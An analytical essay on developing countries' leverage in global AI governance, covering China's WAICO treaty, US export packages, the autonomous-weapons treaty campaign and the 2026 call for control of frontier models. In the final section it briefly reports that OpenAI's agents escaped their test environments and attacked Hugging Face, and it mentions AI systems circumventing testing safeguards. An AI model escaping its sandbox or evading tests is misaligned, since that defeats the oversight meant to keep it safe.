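Votes bring leverage only when a powerful country needs them. In 1968 the superpowers wanted the General Assembly to endorse the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Latin American diplomats could trade their support for changes to the treaty. In 2024 the United States and China each wanted co-sponsors for its own AI resolution, and both texts dealt with developing countries' AI access and skills. By 2026 the United States no longer wanted a UN text on AI, and it made no concessions when it lost a vote by 117 to 2.

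Developing countries could get more from the Assembly by using it to coordinate rules that they can enforce at home. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue help regulators with disclosure requirements, standards for buying AI, and systems for reporting incidents. Countries can adopt all of these without American consent. Most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States, so the companies would have reason to meet conditions that many of those users' governments imposed together. Companies can more easily walk away from one government acting alone, as Nigeria found with Meta.

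The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appoints its co-chairs, who must consult governments on the "common understandings" that replaced the declaration. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could use the review to add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, open talks on a treaty, or close both the Dialogue and the panel. Their positions are far apart. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called in September 2026 for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whose country belongs to the G-77, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the New York meeting will be the last Dialogue unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

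## China's AI cooperation organisation and the competing offers

China founded an international organisation for AI while the UN's capacity fund still had no donor. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten of the 29 were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it only a year earlier.

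China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that António Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. WAICO's official aim is to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

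### Who signed

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, names 37 of the signatories: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes no member of the European Union or the G7, nor does it include India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Still, 13 African states signed the treaty, which will require them to pay annual dues, compared with 12 that signed India's non-binding declaration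 in February.

The 37 countries have nearly half the world's population and territory, according to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC. China alone accounts for 1.4 billion of those people.

### Votes and dues

The best independent account of the agreement is an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law. Any state may join if the Council, on which all members sit, approves. A secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

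The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of its 38 members, or 26, are present. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If only 26 members came and all voted, 18 votes would pass a decision. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it. The 13 African members could therefore block a proposal by voting together, but China could not block one alone.

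This gives developing countries more formal power than they have in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which takes no votes. But China hosts the organisation and supplies most of the technology it will promote, and a small government that depends on both will hesitate to vote against China.

Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the UN's Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. It has not yet set any amounts, so the signatories joined without knowing what they would owe.

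The Council may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided that the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for a project that runs on its own models, if the Council decided that the money met this condition.

### One purpose in four

Article 2 of the agreement lists four purposes. Three concern access and cooperation: making AI available to all, creating a fair and non-discriminatory environment for its development, and closing the gap between countries. The fourth is to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI".

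Article 3 puts still more emphasis on development. It limits WAICO to civilian AI and tasks it with matching suppliers and buyers among its members, building capacity, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. WAICO is also to support joint research and open-source software, and to work with the UN and other bodies. None of these tasks involves testing models before release, reporting incidents or limiting what developers may build. A government therefore has little reason to set V, the value of added safety in the joining condition, much above zero.

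That could change, because WAICO is an unusual place to raise safety, where countries without labs vote alongside China, one of the two countries with most of the world's frontier labs. Magliveras thinks the Council might adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. Members could also use WAICO's task of coordinating rules to ask Chinese developers for test results or incident reports.

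Countries without frontier labs may not want to begin with regulation. At the Shanghai conference where Xi announced the organisation, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, argued that countries first had to be able to seize the technology's opportunities. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

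### Thirty-eight founders, one ratification

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first country to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could not legally exist until two more countries ratified it.

Three is a very low threshold, which Magliveras considers a weakness. An organisation with three members could meet with two present, and those two could take decisions for a body meant to represent much of the world. He expects China to want all the signatories to ratify at about the same time, but nothing obliges them to, and he thinks the organisation's future will be in doubt if membership stays low. A member can leave with a year's notice, after paying what it owes.

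Ratifications will also be better evidence of demand than the signing ceremony was, because a minister can sign quickly, whereas ratifying usually requires the government to justify the dues to its parliament.

### What outsiders get anyway

China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. The figure appears in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, and in *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (闫, 2026), an opinion piece on a state website. Divided equally among the G-77's 134 members, that is about seven places per country each year, which would help a small ministry but would not staff a testing institute.

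China is also building centres for AI applications for members of the African Union, the Arab League, the South-East Asian group ASEAN and BRICS. 闫 credits China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, with cutting the cost of AI for developing countries. The article also mentions hardware, but gives no figures for chips or computing time.

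A country can get nearly all of this without joining WAICO. The training is for developing countries in general. Nigeria qualifies for a centre through the African Union, and Egypt through both the African Union and the Arab League. Mongolia is not among the 37 countries on SESEC's list, yet Enkhbayar said the country was ready to develop AI with China. Nobody can restrict a free download to members. In this respect the offer resembles the nuclear agency's technical projects. Members also get a vote in the Council and a place on the platform that matches buyers with suppliers.

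### What China gets

China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, and its core AI industry was worth about $175 billion, according to Xinhua. Those companies want customers abroad. A platform for matching supply with demand will mostly connect Chinese suppliers with buyers in other countries, because few other members have much to sell.

Technical standards may matter more in the long run. They set how systems exchange data or how a buyer checks that a product works, and a company whose products already comply has an advantage over one that must redesign its products. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology and compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending. It asks whether WAICO's open structure will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. SESEC works for the European side in this competition, but Article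 3 does make aligning standards one of WAICO's tasks.

China could also use WAICO to promote its positions in the UN. Magliveras cites a suggestion that it will, and adds that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN would find them hard to ignore, since it has none of its own.

The Chinese case, as 闫 makes it, is that powerful states used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts for restricting access to nuclear technology at the start of the nuclear age, and that American controls on chip exports repeat this. The history only partly supports the argument. Suppliers did restrict enrichment technology, but only after India's 1974 test, and China is one of the five countries whose weapons the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts. 闫 also praises China for "weaving a web of mutual dependence", but Laos or Togo would depend on China much more than China would depend on them.

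### The American package

The United States offers countries AI technology to buy rather than an organisation to join. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme, in an executive order titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to, and the government can support the sale with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The finance that Michael Kratsios announced in New Delhi is part of this effort.

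For a health ministry that wants a working system next year, such a package may be more useful than a seat on a council in Shanghai. The ministry gets one supplier group responsible for everything, and possibly a loan. But it is still a customer with no say in the programme, and it must repay anything it borrows.

The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Exports must comply with American controls on advanced chips, so the American government can set conditions on who else can access the equipment. Chinese open-weight models carry no such conditions once downloaded, though Chinese data centres and cloud contracts can also create dependence.

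### Pooling money for a model of one's own

Some researchers think that mid-sized economies should stop choosing between the two suppliers and build frontier models together. A 2025 blueprint from Oxford sets out how they might do it, and a 2026 essay from Uppsala takes up the same idea.

A rough calculation shows who could afford a share. Suppose that a pool wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the usual frontier threshold, in 90 days, using Nvidia H100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It needs

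10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

or about $1 billion worth at 2025 prices. Thirteen countries that each contributed as much as Rwanda earmarked for its whole five-year AI policy could just about buy them. They would then have no money left for electricity, buildings, researchers or the failed experiments that come before a successful run. The leading labs will not stand still at 10²⁶ either, and a run ten times as large needs ten times the chips or ten times as long.

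The developing countries that could join as equal partners are probably those that already have resources to contribute. India has engineers and a public stock of more than 38,000 AI chips, though the chips are of mixed types and many users are waiting for them. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have money and energy, and Brazil has a large market and a research base. These are the four countries that Cai and Guan's Fudan University study classes as seeking autonomy. A poorer country could benefit only if the partners shared the finished model. Sharing access would take little beyond the computing power to run the model, but the partners would have to decide to do it.

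### When a rival offer raises the price of a signature

A country joins an agreement when V + B − C > O, where O is the value of staying out. A good offer from a rival raises O only to the extent that signing would make the country lose that offer, though people usually assume that any good offer raises it.

Let X be the value of that offer, and p the share of it that the country would lose by signing. If the country signs, it keeps (1 − p)X. If it stays out, it keeps all of X. The condition becomes

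V + B + (1 − p)X − C > O + X

which simplifies to V + B − C > O + pX. The rival's offer therefore raises the price of the signature by pX. Take V = 2, C = 1 and O = 1, and let a rival offer data centres and models worth 2. If signing would forfeit all of them, the sponsors must provide side benefits above 2. If it would forfeit a quarter, they need 0.5. If the country can keep everything, the rival's offer makes no difference, however generous it is.

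Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have accepted offers from both sides without having to give anything up. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the conference, Xinhua reported. In September it also signed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for control of frontier models. Kenya and South Africa signed both texts too, and all three were already founding members of the Chinese-led organisation when they endorsed the call. Kenya also works with rich countries' safety institutes and with Anthropic.

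American and Chinese hardware is harder to combine. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Using Chinese hardware can make it almost impossible to get advanced American chips, because the seller cares who else has access to the building that houses them.

The value of p would also rise if safety agreements became stricter. The September call asks companies to accept testing before release. If a later treaty required members to block any model that had not passed such tests, a country whose clinics and schools ran on untested Chinese models would have to replace them, and the treaty's sponsors would need to cover that cost or the country would stay out. Members of a pooled project would face a more direct conflict, because the proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would outlaw the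 model they had paid for.

### Why Fudan's researchers doubt there will be a third pole

Cai and Guan think these offers are unlikely in the near term to push developing countries into a bloc of their own that bargains with both powers. They do not predict a South united behind China either, even though they wrote their study for a forum at the same Shanghai conference.

Cai and Guan start by comparing countries' computing infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. They treat ideology and strategic preference as choices that governments make within the limits these set. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 per cent of the American total. An African government may share India's views on sovereignty but cannot act on them in the same way. Dependence on foreign companies, pressure to adapt to other countries' regulations and unequal influence in international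 bodies widen the differences between these countries. They warn against a "Southern romanticism" that overlooks such differences.

WAICO's membership supports this argument. Of the four countries described as seeking autonomy, only Brazil is on SESEC's list of members. India has the legacy of its own AI summit and a chip alliance with Washington, and the Gulf states have other suppliers to consider.

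Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on single issues instead, including open models and AI for public services, where WAICO members and non-members can easily want the same thing. They also want an international channel for funding AI capacity, and mutual recognition of testing tools, so that a test done in one country counts in another. They think it is easy to get developing countries to sign, but that real inclusion would mean those countries could evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and get access to compute.

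They also recommend that contracts with foreign suppliers include clauses against lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays. This bears directly on p, because a ministry with such a clause could move its data and software elsewhere when the contract ends. It could accept a Chinese data centre or an American cloud package now and still be able to sign a safety agreement that its supplier disliked.

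## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The operator of an ordinary armed drone watches a screen and decides to fire at a particular person or vehicle. The user of an autonomous weapon gives it a description of what to attack, such as the heat pattern of a tank, and the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to that description. A landmine is a crude example, because its victim sets it off. The user will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. That is the main worry in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

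The ICRC considers autonomous weapons to exist already. Activists told the Associated Press that some armies had used drones that can strike independently, but not yet widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The two accounts differ partly because the ICRC's definition also covers older systems, such as ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Few campaigners want to ban those older systems. Most want a treaty that bans weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and regulates the rest.

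### Why countries that do not make them took the lead

In 2013, after years of American drone strikes on its territory, Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. Automated Decision Research, a group that tracks governments' positions, counts 130 states that have supported a binding treaty at some point (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Most of them are developing countries.

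A government that doesn't make autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them, and its people could easily be among the victims. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists civil wars in Africa among the conflicts where the spread of drones has prompted calls for a treaty. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it classed as autonomous weapons, to pursue retreating fighters. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets. African campaigners often cite such cases when they warn that foreign armies and manufacturers could use the continent as a testing ground.

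Military ambition seems to predict a government's position on a treaty better than income does. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that India, a leader of the Global South on access to AI, has resisted a treaty alongside Russia and the United States. Brazil is an exception, since it has a substantial arms industry yet is one of the most active supporters of a treaty.

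### Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

In February 2023, Costa Rica invited Latin American and Caribbean governments to San José, where they adopted the Belén Communiqué, the first regional text on autonomous weapons. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reported that 29 states took part, while Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* counts 33 behind the final text. The governments agreed to work together for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty, with the aims of ensuring compliance with international law, respecting ethics, and preventing the weapons' social and humanitarian impact. Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had told an earlier meeting on the subject, "We cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

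The meeting included Caribbean states that had no say in the Geneva convention because they did not belong to it. Seven months later, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. The governments called for "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations (CARICOM, 2023).

The Caribbean governments' reasons were more local than those given at Belén. One was the risk that criminals and terrorist groups would acquire autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. That April the same countries' leaders had described an epidemic of crime and violence "fueled by illegal guns and organized criminal gangs" in CARICOM's *Declaration by Heads of Government on Crime and Violence* (2023). Caribbean countries make few of the guns that kill their citizens, so they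 had reason to expect that a new weapon would also reach them from abroad.

*Caribbean moving against killer robots* (Richards, 2023) reports that the governments also feared that gaps in technology would leave them more vulnerable, and wanted to be able to "meaningfully engage" in negotiations. In the same text, they asked for both protection and the capacity to negotiate.

In Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS also called for a binding treaty. Mali and Niger, which had opposed a UN resolution on the subject a few months earlier, had already announced they were leaving the bloc. By 2026 support for a treaty had spread across the continent. The African Group in Geneva backed a binding instrument in March, and in September it called the draft under discussion a sufficient basis for negotiations.

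Speaking as a group matters for small delegations. Automated Decision Research found that only 49 countries spoke in the March session, for themselves or for a group, and that 26 did most of the talking. Thirteen of the 26 supported a treaty, eight did not and five had not declared a position. It names no African state among the most active speakers.

### The General Assembly votes

Austria and other supporters also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Each year the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a resolution, and the full Assembly votes on it a few weeks later.

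| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Opponents in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the 2023 committee result and also lists Niger among the opponents. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) gives the Assembly result. The number in favour fell between the two votes mostly because fewer countries voted. The later results appear in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military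 Domain*, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In the 2026 committee vote, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The United States voted for the first resolution and against the third. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025, India neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. China abstained in 2024 and 2025.

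None of these resolutions restricts a weapon, which partly explains the large majorities. In 2023 governments asked the Secretary-General to collect views, and in 2024 they arranged talks in New York that every UN member could attend. In 2025 they urged the parties to the Geneva convention to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". When the Assembly made a more specific demand, for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, only 118 states voted in favour, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

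### How one government can stop a text in Geneva

The Geneva convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. In 2021 the convention's Sixth Review Conference ended without agreement on a treaty, notably because of Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International. A military power can also block progress without rejecting a proposal outright. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that some states have refused to confirm the rules of procedure, kept observers out or insisted on informal meetings.

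The rule lets a military power such as the United States or Russia block a new protocol to the convention, even though the protocol would bind only the states that accept it. That state could instead let the others adopt the protocol and then not join. By objecting, it prevents them from making a rule among themselves under the convention.

In 1995 the convention's members agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and all the major military powers later accepted the ban. Supporters of the Geneva talks hope to repeat this, because a treaty that includes the countries that make autonomous weapons would protect people far better than one that doesn't. But the major powers gave up little in 1995, whereas they now consider autonomous weapons central to future wars.

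From 2024 onwards the experts' group in Geneva, under a Dutch chair, wrote and revised a draft without deciding whether the result would be binding. In September 2026 the 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

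### November 2026: two more years

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand proposed opening treaty negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. If all 98 belonged to the convention, they made up 77 per cent of its members, and a two-thirds rule would have required only 86 states.

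They did not get the mandate. On 21 November the parties instead gave the experts' group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The group could previously write only the "elements" of an instrument, so the campaign made some progress. Any one government can still block a binding text when the experts finish.

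The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also raised procedural objections. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent.

Russia is right that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty agree, and the Assembly's resolutions affirm it, but supporters don't think those laws are enough. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm, and it is unclear how a commander can do this without knowing whom the weapon will strike. American officials have argued that more accurate autonomous weapons could spare civilians. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves open who would be responsible for a mistake.

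The Swiss government and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

### Treaties without the main possessors

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without those that object. Campaigners discussed this after the failure in 2021, and governments have done it before.

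In 1996 the Geneva convention's members agreed on tighter limits for anti-personnel landmines, but not a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. The treaty also requires members to help with mine clearance and care for survivors if they are able to. Mozambique, once among the most heavily mined countries, declared itself free of known minefields in 2015.

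The landmine ban did not stop Russia, which never joined it, from laying mines across Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Swissinfo counts these withdrawals among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. In the UN General Assembly that year, 159 states still voted for a resolution supporting the treaty, with only Russia against and 19 abstaining.

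The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 has changed much less. By October 2025 it had 74 parties and 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed, and no country has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They accepted some new duties, such as refusing to host other countries' weapons, and made a legal statement that nuclear weapons are unacceptable.

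The landmine treaty achieved more than the nuclear weapons ban because many of its members owned the weapon and had to give it up. Few supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have many of them now. But that is likely to change as cheap drones and software spread, and a treaty agreed before then could stop many countries from building up stocks.

A treaty without the countries that make autonomous weapons could also address some of the fears behind the regional texts. Members could ban foreign armies and companies from testing the weapons on their territory, and they could cooperate against smuggling. They could not stop a non-member from using the weapons against them. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update can let a drone fire without an operator's approval. Inspectors can count landmines, but they may not be able to tell from the outside how a drone makes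 its decisions.

A vote in the General Assembly is another way around a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by vote. The United States and Russia never ratified it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons probably have enough votes to do the same, but many would rather wait for the major powers than go ahead without them.

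### A safety demand that developing countries made themselves

For the Caribbean governments, a rule against autonomous weapons would directly serve both safety and development. Armed violence was already one of their main domestic problems, and its costs fell on the health and social budgets that development depends on. They wanted the protection itself, so they did not ask to be paid for supporting the rule. At Bletchley, by contrast, ministers from developing countries signed a text about frontier risks and then spoke mostly about investment and skills.

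The campaign also had support from outside the South. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have been as persistent as Mexico or Costa Rica, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, helped organise the Port of Spain conference. This support supplied expertise and perhaps some of the wording, but it does not explain why the Caribbean governments wrote about gangs or why African states kept speaking for a treaty in Geneva.

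Some of these states are now gaining a place in forums where they once had none. Trinidad and Tobago has joined the Geneva convention (ICRC, 2025). Kenya will host the next summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi in April 2027 (Just Security, 2026). The Netherlands started that summit series, which is separate from the convention.

Most of the agreements that offer developing countries help with AI don't cover military AI. The General Assembly's scientific panel and dialogue also exclude it. Two days after the Geneva conference ended, Guterres called autonomous weapons "absolutely unacceptable" at a summit in Barbados, although military AI was not on the agenda. He said the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, allAfrica reported. A Caribbean government can therefore end up discussing chatbots and armed drones in separate meetings, even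 if the same company supplies the software for both.

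## The 2026 calls to control frontier models: who signed and who objected

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked governments to help restrain AI companies. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The signatories probably had that attack in mind when they described AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

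### Demands that the signatories cannot enforce

In the text published by the President of Finland, leaders call on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing". A company can change its own protocol. Governments can require testing by law, but the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier labs, did not sign. For Kenya or Norway, making this demand is therefore a form of public pressure.

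The leaders also want independent evaluators to have "sufficient access" but do not define the term, so a company could offer only a chat window and say that it had complied. Evaluators could use the chat window to test how well the product's safeguards hold, but they would need access to the model without its safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got past them.

Governments should coordinate standards, tell one another about serious incidents and "ensure" that every region has access to scientists, skills and testing that it can trust. "Ensure" is much stronger than "welcome" in the Bletchley Declaration. But it applies to governments in general, so no particular government has to give Nairobi a trainer or a test result, just as no single donor had to provide a fixed share of the $100 billion in climate finance. Access to testing is also ambiguous, since it could mean a certificate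 from London that a model is safe or a laboratory in Nairobi that can check.

The leaders want UN members only to "explore" an international institution, which would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Somebody would first have to define those thresholds. Ministers in Seoul took on this task in 2024, but the Paris summit's statement the next year did not mention it.

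The signatories promise to do all of this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That is a low bar, because they could keep the promise without narrowing the gap. Suppose a bank in Helsinki gets a new model on release day and a clinic in Nakuru gets it a year later, when the price has fallen. If testing delays the release by three months, both wait three months longer and the gap is still a year.

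### Seven signatures from the South and its edges

The Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. Others could still sign.

Seven of the first 20 states to sign are in the Global South or on its edges: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands. Of the 12 such countries that signed at Bletchley, only Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the Emirates signed this time. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia did not.

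Brazil and India were still signing joint texts with Western governments. Jahangir and Hendrix report that, at about the same time, both signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the European Union, Canada and Kenya.

The published call does not record why each government joined or who asked for which wording. Speeches that week show some of the reasons. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the Assembly that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, and signing early is one way to get it. Türkiye called for a UN convention, which goes well beyond exploring an institution.

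The others' likely reasons can be inferred from their circumstances. Kenya already tests models with richer countries' institutes, so it could supply some of the trusted evaluation that the leaders want to spread. The Emirates build their own models, and being a sponsor could help them influence which developers the rules cover. Kazakhstan, like Kenya and South Africa, had joined the Chinese-led WAICO in July, and it seems to sign whatever won't harm its relations with either side. Bahrain's motive is the hardest to infer.

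The presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed in person. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which may mean that their leaders were less supportive or just busy.

The clause on the access gap would suit Kenya or South Africa, so they may have asked for it. But Finland and Norway could equally have written it to attract African signatures, and the final text doesn't show which happened.

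### Pakistan's condition

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his country took calls for it seriously. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", because a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control access to the technology.

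If only the leading labs slowed down, countries behind them would gain. If a Pakistani developer were 24 months behind and kept working while the leaders stopped for six months, it would be 18 months behind when they resumed. Whether a slowdown amounts to gatekeeping depends on its terms. A limit that also bound developers far from the frontier would preserve the 24-month gap. A lab that stopped releasing models but kept using its best ones for its own research could widen the gap while appearing to show restraint.

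Testing costs could have a similar effect. If an independent evaluation cost $2 million, it would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20 per cent to that of a $10 million model. Rules that apply only above a certain capability avoid this, as long as the threshold stays high enough to exclude small developers.

Access to finished models is a separate worry, and Dar had a recent example. Newsday (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued a directive preventing foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful model. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, then led talks at the G7 summit in Évian on releasing the most advanced models through "trusted partners". According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Macron planned to push for European access. That would solve the problem for France,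 but Pakistan is not in the G7 and would still need to be accepted as a trusted partner.

The American directive shows that one government can decide which foreigners may use a model, and a strict treaty would probably leave that power in place. It doesn't show that safety agreements lead to gatekeeping, because no such agreement required it. A treaty's sponsors could meet most of Pakistan's condition by exempting developers below the frontier and guaranteeing foreign users access to any model that passes the treaty's tests, but the September signatories offered neither.

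### Nigeria, Argentina and India

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, read President Bola Tinubu's statement to the Assembly: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Shettima accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform health care, education, farming and government. Nigeria argues that a poor country loses more than a rich one by being too cautious, because it has more to gain from growth.

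The strength of this argument depends on how large the gains are, and forecasts differ widely. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, or 0.4 per cent a year. The World Bank has said that AI could deliver a century's worth of development in a decade if countries fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Both forecasts come from a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A year's delay would be disastrous on the World Bank's forecast but would matter much less than a bad harvest on the IMF's.

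However, testing new frontier models would not make Nigeria wait for most of what Shettima listed, because clinics and schools can use models already on sale. Testing might delay the next generation by some months, which would matter little to a Nigerian hospital without reliable power. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, so its government has not always thought safety texts paranoid. It also did not sign the New Delhi Declaration, which barely mentioned danger, so a dislike of alarmist texts doesn't explain all its absences.

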